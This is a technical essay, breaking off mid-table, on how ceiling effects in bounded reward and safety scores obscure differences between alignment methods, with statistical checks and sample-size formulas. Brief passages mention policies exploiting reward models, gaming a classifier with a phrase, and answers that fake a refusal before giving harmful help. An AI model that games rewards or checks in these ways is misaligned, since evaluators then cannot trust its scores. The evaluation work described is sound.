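# Ceiling effects in bounded reward scores: comparing alignment methods when scores near their maximum

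## Alignment methods, bounded scores and ceiling effects

Alignment training brings a language model's answers closer to what people want by making them more helpful, less harmful and more faithful to the instruction. Researchers usually compare alignment methods by giving every trained model the same prompts, scoring the answers and averaging the scores. Many of these scores are bounded, meaning they have a fixed minimum and maximum, like a probability or a rating out of ten. When several models score close to the maximum, the differences between them shrink or vanish from the results, which statisticians call a ceiling effect.

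Suppose a safety classifier estimates the probability that each answer is harmless. One model averages 0.986 and another 0.994, so a results table with two decimals shows 0.99 for both. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the first model gives 14 harmful answers per thousand and the second gives 6, less than half as many. The gap between their scores is small because both are within 0.014 of the maximum of 1. Printing more decimals helps only if the gap is larger than the chance variation between samples of prompts. It doesn't reveal improvements that have no effect on the score once an answer is plainly harmless, such as a more useful explanation of a refusal.

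### The methods under comparison

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how desirable an action is. A policy is the rule the program uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the action is a whole answer, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Each alignment method produces one policy. The reference policy is the model before alignment training, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on example answers.

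Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given prompt it is a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the trained and reference policies are the same, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. If the reference policy picks between two answers with equal probability and the trained policy picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. Most alignment methods aim, directly or indirectly, at a high average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times this divergence. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy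 among the kinds of answer on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update, then trains the policy on its own answers to raise the scores the reward model gives them.

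Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It does not change the policy's parameters, but it requires N generations for every prompt.

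*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which resembles PPO but drops the critic, a second network that estimates expected reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also gives this formula. If every answer in a group reaches the reward ceiling, every difference from the mean is zero, and the group gives the policy no reward signal.

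Published comparisons of these methods disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites one study in which PPO did better than DPO after careful tuning and another in which DPO could match PPO, given good preference data. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier found that DPO did better than PPO in an experiment with film reviews. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward that any method could reach at each level of KL divergence, on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-N came close to the limit on both tasks, though at the high end it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short. Tuning, data and task could each explain some of the disagreement between studies, as could the score, if it left no room for one method to beat another.

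### Four kinds of bounded score

Ceiling effects occur in scores with a fixed maximum. Four kinds are in common use: a classifier's probability, a pass rate, a capped rating, and a win rate against a fixed opponent. A typical reward model outputs a number with no fixed maximum.

The score in the opening example is a classifier's probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, but the practical maximum may be lower. It depends on how confident the classifier is on the clearest case anyone could write, and therefore on how the classifier was trained. A policy's headroom is the difference between its score and this practical maximum.

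A pass rate is the share of answers that pass a check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the form common in mathematics training, where a program scores an answer 1 if it matches the correct solution and 0 otherwise. Safety testing uses a pass rate called the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives no harmful help. The maximum pass rate is 100%, and harder prompts require a better policy to reach it. Errors in the answer key can lower the attainable maximum somewhat.

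The designer of a capped scale, such as 1 to 10, sets the maximum score, but the judge strongly affects how easily answers reach it. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared several LLM judges, language models that grade answers, on the same candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, gave mostly scores near 10. Since the solutions were the same, the crowding came from the judges. A judge that spreads its scores is not necessarily more accurate, though. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found the same crowding when choosing a model to write summaries. An LLM judge rated five models' summaries of research papers, government reports and patents for freedom from invented content, and every average was at least 9.972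 out of 10.

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a policy wins against a fixed opponent, such as the human-written summaries that Rafailov and colleagues used. If the opponent is weak, policies of quite different quality all win nearly every time and so score close to the ceiling. A high win rate also does not guarantee good answers. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, an answer that opens with a superficial refusal and then supplies malicious instructions may beat one that supplies them outright, but it is still unsafe.

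### Ceiling and floor effects in statistics

Psychologists and survey researchers encountered ceiling effects long before anyone trained a language model. Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, identify two features in dictionary definitions of a ceiling effect. Scores bunch near the top, so the measure stops responding to changes in the underlying quantity, and the spread of the scores shrinks, which disrupts statistical tests that rely on it. For alignment methods, the underlying quantity is latent quality, meaning whatever unbounded property of the answers the score compresses into its fixed range.

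The standard illustration of a ceiling effect is a survey question about income whose highest box is "$100,000 or more". Households earning $110,000 and $900,000 tick the same box, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. *Distorted correlations among censored data* (Barchard and Russell, 2023) describes a test for ten-year-olds with one easy problem and one hard one. Many pupils get full marks on the easy problem, including some who are a year ahead, and many get zero on the hard one, including some who are a year behind.

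The share of top scores that counts as a ceiling effect is a matter of convention. Clinical researchers often use a threshold of more than 15% of respondents with the highest possible score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures in Japan, follows this rule. The rule is harder to apply to a classifier's probabilities, which can cluster around 0.99 without any answer scoring exactly 1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rejects any universal threshold and defines saturation as a reduced ability to discriminate among the models of interest. By this definition, a test is saturated when the best policies score near the maximum and can't be reliably distinguished, though it may still separate weaker policies well.

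A high score can also be accurate. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, distinguish a ceiling in the scale from a limit in the performance. At a scale's ceiling, the top score replaces a higher value that the scale could not record. A learner who has reached their best possible performance has no higher value to record, so it would be a mistake to treat their score as a substitute for one.

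### Compression and censoring

Scores lose differences near the top in two ways, and the remedies differ.

Compression happens when latent quality passes through an S-shaped curve that flattens towards the maximum. The usual curve is the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number $z$ into a probability $p$. Each improvement in $z$ still raises $p$, but near the top it raises it by very little. The inverse of the curve is the log-odds, or logit:

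$$z = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, 0.99 about 4.6 and 0.999 about 6.9. The two models in the opening example, at 0.986 and 0.994, have log-odds of 4.25 and 5.11. The same difference in log-odds would separate a model at 0.50 from one at 0.70.

Šimkovic and colleagues explain the idea with the speed of light. Adding to that speed never produces a higher one, so ordinary addition fails near the limit. The solution is to convert speeds to an unbounded scale, add them there and convert back. Log-odds provide such a scale for scores with a minimum and a maximum. Choosing log-odds is an assumption, however, because any strictly increasing function from the bounded range to the whole number line is formally admissible. Equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in quality only if the score is a logistic function of quality. This assumption is better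 justified for win rates than for most scores, because in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of preferences in RLHF, the probability that one answer beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

Censoring is harsher. Every value above a cut-off $b$ receives the same score:

$$y = \begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } y^{*} < b \\ b & \text{if } y^{*} \ge b \end{cases}$$

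Here $y^{*}$ is the true value and $y$ the recorded one. The income survey censors values, and so does a judge who would have scored one answer 10 and another 12 but gives both 10 because the scale stops there. Compression preserves the order of the policies, and an analyst can undo it if the scores are precise enough. Censoring destroys the order above the cut-off, and taking log-odds can't recover it because the log-odds of exactly 1 are infinite. An analyst can still estimate the hidden values by assuming a shape for their distribution, as the Tobit model does, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on that assumption.

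Real scores often mix censoring and compression. Rounding a compressed probability to two decimals adds censoring, because every value from 0.985 up to 0.995 becomes 0.99. A pass rate censors each item, since a barely adequate answer and an excellent one both count as a pass, but the average over many items of varied difficulty behaves more like a compressed score.

### Three explanations for a near-tie at the top

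When two policies get almost the same score near the maximum, the methods that trained them may be equally good, the score's upper bound may have compressed a real difference, or noise may obscure a difference that more data could reveal.

A dispute in psychology shows how hard it is to tell whether an effect is absent or hidden by a ceiling. In 2008 Simone Schnall reported that people who had just read words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication with the same materials found no difference between the groups. Schnall replied that a ceiling had hidden the effect, because ratings in the replication were higher overall, with many more at the top of the ten-point scale. Šimkovic and colleagues list the reanalyses that followed. A Tobit model found no significant effect, and a Bayesian analysis suggested that there was none. In a simulation, the replication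 had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size despite the ceiling. The reanalyses favour a true absence of effect, but with a 16 to 30% chance of missing an effect of that size, the replication may have missed it through bad luck.

The summaries that Fahimi and colleagues studied are a harder case. On 445 legal contracts, eight models' average ratings for not inventing content all rounded to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a range of only 0.00225. The models differed more in the share of names and other key attributes their summaries kept, which ran from 0.14 for GPT-4o to 0.46 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But that share measures what the models left out, and they could still be equally good at not making things up. A fact-by-fact count of faithfulness is more relevant. It ran from 0.95 to 1.00, which is some reason to suspect that the rating was too close to its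 maximum to show differences between the models.

Scores well below the maximum can sometimes rule out a ceiling effect as the reason methods tie. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), DPO, GRPO and PPO average 7.39, 7.35 and 7.37 on one of the models tested. The same policies score as high as 9.30 in single categories, so the averages had room to rise and a ceiling is a poor explanation for the tie. Part of the tie comes from averaging, which hides larger differences in categories such as reasoning, where the three methods score 6.95, 6.40 and 7.40.

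When two methods have similar scores near the maximum, further measurement can distinguish between the possible explanations. If noise is hiding a real difference, testing more prompts of the same kind should reveal a consistent gap. If the scores are too close to the maximum to show a difference, the gap should appear with harder prompts, a stronger opponent or a finer scale. If the methods are equally good, their scores should stay similar in all of these tests.

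## Checking whether a score has reached its ceiling

Much of the evidence for or against a ceiling is in the individual scores behind each average, so the checks that take the least work start there. Later checks need some relabelling by hand or extra policies for comparison.

### Plotting the scores

A mean of 0.97 can come from different distributions of scores. If a classifier gives every answer about 0.97, the policy may have reached the classifier's practical maximum. If it gives 97 out of 100 answers a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0, a better policy could still fix those three. A histogram of the individual scores distinguishes these cases.

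For a classifier's probabilities, the histogram should use log-odds, because on an ordinary probability axis all values above 0.95 fall into one or two bars. It helps to draw a separate histogram for each policy, including the reference policy. A ceiling is likely if the trained policies' scores all cluster at the same value while the reference policy's scores spread out below it.

Each test set also needs its own plot. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests that reports one overall score. Four of its datasets plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and almost every model passed almost every item. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 0.67. A plain average of the four pass rates would be about 0.87, which hides how little room for improvement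 is left on the first three.

### Counting answers at or near the maximum

The 15% rule from clinical research can miss a ceiling because it counts only respondents with the highest possible score. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* reports on a questionnaire about satisfaction with anti-clotting treatment. Only 10.3% of patients had the maximum total of 75, so the questionnaire passed. But 43.1% scored above 69, and even a rise to the maximum would have been too small for the questionnaire to detect in any one of them.

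For an LLM judge, the evaluator can decide which scores count as near the maximum by having the judge score the same answers several times. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 varied much more. If a judge's score often changes by a point between readings, a 9 and a 10 are effectively the same, and both belong in the count of scores near the maximum. Repeated scoring measures only consistency, not accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake each time.

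On a pass-or-fail test, every pass is a maximum score, so the share of top scores equals the pass rate. The number of prompts that every policy passes is more useful. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Every generative model gave the same answer on 1,685 items, or 8%. Most of these answers were correct, and a large share were to safety items.

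Prompts that every policy passes easily raise all their scores equally. Suppose two policies pass 960 and 940 of 1,000 prompts, and both easily pass the same 900. On the remaining 100, they pass 60 and 40. Leaving out the easy prompts widens the gap in pass rate from 2 to 20 percentage points, but it adds no evidence, because the difference is still the same 20 passes.

### Estimating the highest attainable score

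A perfect policy may still score below 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 3% of items, a policy that gets everything right will usually score about 97%. *TamilEOT* (2026) contains a worked estimate of this kind for a test of whether a telephone speaker has finished talking. Two sources of evidence agreed on the label for 62.3% of the test clips, and a human check found 99.3% of those labels correct. Where the sources disagreed, 93.5% were correct. The highest attainable accuracy is therefore about

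$$0.623 \times 0.993 + 0.377 \times 0.935 = 0.971.$$

The best model scored 86.13%, about 11 points below the estimated ceiling, so wrong labels were not limiting its score. The estimate is based on 197 clips checked by one listener, who made three wrong judgments.

Samples of this size can reveal 11 points of headroom, but not one or two. If an evaluator finds 6 wrong labels among 200, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The attainable score could therefore be between about 94% and 99%, so the evaluator cannot tell whether two policies scoring 95% and 97% have reached it.

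An audit can also focus on the items that good models fail. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, with automatic tests to check a model's code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. If those tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

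But flawed tasks are not always impossible, so subtracting their share from 100% can put the ceiling too low. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and there was evidence that it had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated review with human supervision judged 27.4% of its 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Those shares imply a ceiling of about 73% or 66%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

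Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. These errors raise scores, while errors that reject correct answers lower the highest attainable score, so an evaluator needs to count the two kinds separately. The same applies to a safety grader, which may miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones.

With answers from many models, an evaluator can look for wrong labels without rereading every item. Land and Bikel modelled the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ matches the answer key on item $i$:

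$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $c_i$ is the success rate of very weak models. The item's ceiling, $d_i$, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. To find bad labels, Land and Bikel fitted each item once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$. If the zero-ceiling version fits better, stronger models match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 items this method ranked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, according to a strong model that weighed several other models' judgments.

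The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. In either case, part of its high score came from matching suspected labeling errors. A score above the estimated ceiling is a reason to inspect a policy's answers on disputed items before calling that policy the best.

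### Testing policies that are known to differ

The most direct check is to score policies known to differ in quality. If their scores don't differ, the score can't be trusted to separate two alignment methods. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are a convenient source of such policies.

*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which trained a small Hindi model, computed the rank correlation between score and number of training steps on ten benchmarks, and dropped those that were noisy or didn't follow training progress. Most of the ten had a correlation above 0.5. A high correlation over a whole training run doesn't rule out a ceiling, because a score that climbs steeply at first and then goes flat can still correlate well with training steps. To detect a ceiling, the evaluator should repeat the calculation on the later checkpoints alone.

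A difference between checkpoints also has to be larger than the score's random movement. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as the gap between the best and worst model divided by the mean score, and noise as the standard deviation over one model's last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. It then measures how often small models trained on different data rank in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated well with this agreement, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. Near a ceiling, low noise alone doesn't show that a score can still distinguish checkpoints, because crowding scores near the maximum shrinks both random movement and real differences.

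*Olmo 3* (2025) used this ratio, calculated from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and ten outside models of similar scale, to choose its tests. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

All three projects applied the check to pretraining, where models usually improve steadily. In alignment training, a later checkpoint may be worse, for example if the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. The check can also miss a ceiling if the known difference is too large. A score may separate the reference policy from a fully trained one but fail to separate policies near the top of its range. Comparing two late checkpoints, with independent evidence that one is better, tests the top of the range more directly.

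Another option is to create a difference deliberately and check whether the score detects it. Gupta and colleagues wrote instructions that made models show ten unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves. They ran 50 test conversations with each altered model and 50 with the unaltered one. The score separated the two for every behaviour except self-promotion. They read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was little difference to detect. When a score fails this kind of test, someone has to read the transcripts before concluding that it has reached its ceiling.

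Models that tie on easy items can still differ in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers selected the items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved. An LLM judge compared pairs of newer models' correct solutions to these items, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict how well each model would do on the harder items. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the squared error from assuming that every new model equaled the average earlier one. In mathematics and science, however, the method failed to beat that assumption in four of ten periods. Comparing passing answers side by side is still a sensible next step when a score fails to separate policies that ought to differ.

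### Saturation and stagnation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is and which kinds of test it affects. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation may end when a better kind of model arrives, without any change to the benchmark.

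The study compared the top five models on each of 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen from developers' reports and widely cited papers. Its saturation index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.7 or above counts as high. The index was high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and on 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

Age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. High saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The age trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was a notable predictor in a regression that included the other properties. Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because the index divides the gap between models by a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

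Several popular safeguards made no clear difference. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Benchmarks with open-ended answers resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones, and those with varied prompts did no better than those with templated prompts. Citation counts didn't predict saturation once the analysis adjusted for benchmark age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

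The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. It uses the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a benchmark can have a high index even when its top scores are far below 100%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% and the index was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, the top score was only about 79%, but the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues regard LiveBench as stagnated, so the benchmarks counted as saturated, nearly half of the total, include some that have stagnated.

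A score well below 100% may still be at its real limit. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to tests of different types. Mathematics tests with high index values had near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests also had high values, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to writing prompts leaving out much of what decides whether a reader will like the result, so that no model can reach full marks. However, the same pattern would appear if the models had all stopped improving for some other reason.

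### Calculating the saturation index

The calculation starts with the best score $s_1$ and the $k$-th best score $s_k$ on a test of $n$ items. The standard error of their difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_k(1-s_k)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

Here $n^{\alpha}$ is the effective number of items, $n_{\text{eff}}$, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

The index $S$ then depends on the number of standard errors between the two scores:

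$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_k}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the standard error is the usual one for two independent samples. Akhtar and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, which replaces the number of items with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. This is a practical choice, and sampling theory doesn't supply the value. For 1,000 items and scores of 0.96 and 0.94, it decides the result:

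| $\alpha$ | Effective number of items | SE | $R$ | $S$ | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.308 | 0.06 | 0.996 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 31.6 | 0.055 | 0.37 | 0.88 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0097 | 2.05 | 0.015 | Low |

The study's sensitivity analysis shows the same weakness. When Akhtar and colleagues changed $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) kept the same level. Changing $\alpha$ to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88 and left 23.3% at the same level. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave a correlation of 0.92 and left 48.3% at the same level. Most benchmarks that changed level moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore a fair guide to which of two benchmarks is more crowded at the top, but a level such as "high" is weak evidence about a single benchmark.

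A low $S$ also doesn't mean that the models are statistically distinguishable at the chosen $\alpha$. The usual 95% threshold, $R = 1.96$, corresponds to $S = 0.02$, near the bottom of the "low" range. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, the first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart, with $R = 1.23$ and $S = 0.22$. That gap would count as noise by the 95% threshold. With $\alpha = 1$, $R$ is about 8.7, far above the threshold. On MATH-500, $R$ is only 1.4 even with $\alpha = 1$, so sampling noise alone could explain the gap between the first and fifth models.

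### Comparing two or three methods

Akhtar and colleagues designed the index for leaderboards with at least five strong models, and its value depends on the number of models. Suppose all the policies have the same true pass rate and their errors are independent. With $\alpha = 1$, the best and worst of five policies will differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average, which gives $S \approx 0.07$. Two policies will differ by about 0.8 standard errors on average, which gives $S \approx 0.53$. Two policies therefore look more saturated than five equally good ones, so values from a two-method comparison can't be compared with the published ones.

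The formula also doesn't account for the compared methods usually answering the same prompts, so the saturation index is the same however much their failures overlap. In the example with scores of 0.96 and 0.94, the policies fail 40 and 60 prompts. In a paired analysis, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors if the better policy's 40 failures are all among the other's 60, and about 2.0 if the two sets of failures don't overlap.

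When a classifier's probabilities have mean $s$, their variance is at most $s(1-s)$, and it reaches that maximum only if every score is 0 or 1. When most answers score close to 0.97, the true standard error is much smaller than the one computed from $s(1-s)$, so the index exaggerates saturation. Using the standard deviation of the actual scores avoids this problem. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which can be larger than the difference between methods.

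Alignment methods tend to start from the same reference policy and often use the same preference data, so their scores may be close because the policies are similar. Scoring the reference policy and a clearly stronger model as well helps distinguish this from a ceiling. If the methods score 0.95 and 0.96 and the stronger model scores 0.99, a better policy could have scored higher. If the stronger model also scores 0.96, a ceiling is the more likely explanation.

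## Working out what a ceiling does to a comparison

When the checks point to a ceiling, the next step is to estimate how large a difference between methods it could be hiding. An evaluator can work out much of this from the shape of the logistic curve before running more tests.

### How far a gain shrinks near the top

Suppose a score $s$ is a logistic function of latent quality $r$, so that $s = \sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$. Differentiating gives the slope of the curve:

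$$\frac{ds}{dr} = \frac{e^{-r}}{(1+e^{-r})^2} = s(1-s)$$

A small gain in quality raises the score by about $s(1-s)$ times the gain. This multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same small gain raises the score about 25 times less at 0.99 than at 0.5. The slope changes over larger gains, so reading the values off the curve is safer. A one-unit gain in $r$ raises a score of 0.500 to 0.731, but it raises 0.982 only to 0.993.

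The improvement is easier to see in the failure rate, $1-s$. When the score is near its maximum, the failure rate is roughly $e^{-r}$, so each extra unit of quality cuts it by about 63%. When the score rises from 0.982 to 0.993, failures fall from 18 per thousand to 7.

All this assumes that one logistic curve describes the whole score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same assumption when it takes a curve meant for single questions and applies it to a model's average over a group of questions, and it acknowledges that this involves some simplification. The simplification matters most when prompts differ widely in difficulty. If each prompt $i$ has its own pass probability $p_i$ and its own logistic curve of the same steepness, the slope of the average score is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which works out as

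$$s(1-s) - \mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

So $s(1-s)$ is an upper limit on the slope. Suppose a policy has a 99.9% chance of passing each of 96% of the prompts in a test and a 2% chance of passing each of the rest. Its average score is about 0.96, so $s(1-s)$ is 0.038, but the true slope is only 0.0017, because almost every prompt is too easy or too hard for a small improvement to change its pass rate much.

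Wrong labels also flatten the curve. If they limit the attainable score to $d$, the slope becomes $s(d-s)/d$. The curve is as flat for a policy that scores 0.96 on a test with an attainable maximum of 0.97 as it is for a policy that scores 0.99 on a test with a maximum of 1.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Random variation also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gap between policies. The standard error of a pass rate $p$ over $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of 25. A fixed difference in quality therefore produces a gap 25 times smaller, while the standard error is only 5 times smaller. The evaluator needs 25 times as many prompts to detect the difference as reliably.

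Let $\delta$ be the difference between two policies in log-odds and $p$ the average of their pass rates. The gap in pass rate is about $\delta p(1-p)$, and with $n$ prompts per policy its standard error is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. For a reliable test, the gap has to be $z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta}$ standard errors wide. The usual choices are $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$, which gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Solving for $n$ gives

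$$n \approx \frac{2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2}{\delta^2\, p(1-p)}.$$

The same result follows from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, which *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression* (Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen, 1998) checked against simulations. The formula gave a total of 1,443 observations for distinguishing rates of 5% and 10% with 95% power, and the simulated power was 95.8%. Distinguishing pass rates of 95% and 90% is the same problem. The log-odds version is an approximation for small gaps, and it gives about 7% too few observations for a gap this large.

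The table gives the number of prompts each policy needs for 80% power, both for a fixed gap in log-odds and for a fixed gap in percentage points.

| Average pass rate | Prompts for a log-odds gap of 0.5 | That gap in percentage points | Prompts for a gap of 1 percentage point | That gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 250 | 12.4 | 39,200 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 4.5 | 14,100 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 1,320 | 2.4 | 7,460 | 0.21 |
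| 0.99 | 6,340 | 0.5 | 1,550 | 1.11 |

Near the ceiling, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. With 1,320 prompts at 95% or 6,340 at 99%, each policy fails about 65 times on average. At 99.9%, the formula gives almost 63,000 prompts, which is again about 63 failures per policy. If each policy has failed only five times, the test is very unlikely to detect a log-odds gap of 0.5, even with thousands of prompts.

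If the two scores in the opening example, 0.986 and 0.994, were pass rates, an evaluator would need about 2,430 prompts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 prompts per policy, the expected failures are 7 and 3, and the chance of detecting the difference is roughly one in four. These figures assume a separate random sample of prompts for each policy. A paired comparison usually needs fewer prompts. The figures also leave out variation between training runs, which more prompts won't reduce.

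Harder prompts are often cheaper than more prompts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, choose each question by its Fisher information, which measures how much an answer reveals about a model's ability:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{(p'(\theta))^2}{p(\theta)\,(1-p(\theta))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $p$ is its chance of answering correctly and $p'$ is the slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$. For the simple logistic curve, $p' = p(1-p)$, so the information is also $p(1-p)$, which is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The method picks at random from the five most informative questions remaining, updates the ability estimate after each answer and stops when the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, which has 5,600 questions, estimates from 41 questions differed from the full-test estimates by 0.157 on average, on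 a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. That error is small for sorting thousands of models, but it could be larger than the difference between two closely matched alignment methods.

### Small gaps that are statistically significant

If the gap is fixed in percentage points, the relationship with $p(1-p)$ reverses. For a gap of $\Delta$, the required number of prompts is

$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2}{\Delta^2},$$

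which falls as the pass rate approaches 1. A gap of one percentage point takes about 39,200 prompts per policy to detect around 50%, but only 1,550 around 99%. At 99% this gap is a large difference in quality, since one policy fails three times as often as the other (1.5% against 0.5%).

Much smaller gaps can also be statistically significant. With 12,000 prompts per policy, a test will usually detect the difference between 99.6% and 99.8%, which is two failures per thousand. That difference is serious if a failure means giving working instructions for a weapon. It is trivial when a failure is only a missing disclaimer, and it may then be smaller than the error rate of the labels.

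Classifier probabilities can make trivial gaps look convincing. Suppose a classifier gives nearly every answer about 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.005. With 1,000 answers per policy, averages of 0.9700 and 0.9705 differ by 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant. But one policy might have gained its 0.0005 by using a phrase that slightly raises the classifier's score. The test shows only that the averages differ by more than chance would explain, so the evaluator still has to decide how large a gap would matter, preferably before seeing the results.

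### When two averages rank policies differently

Compression can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose every answer from policy A has log-odds of 3, while 90% of policy B's answers have log-odds of 6 and the other 10% have log-odds of 0.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
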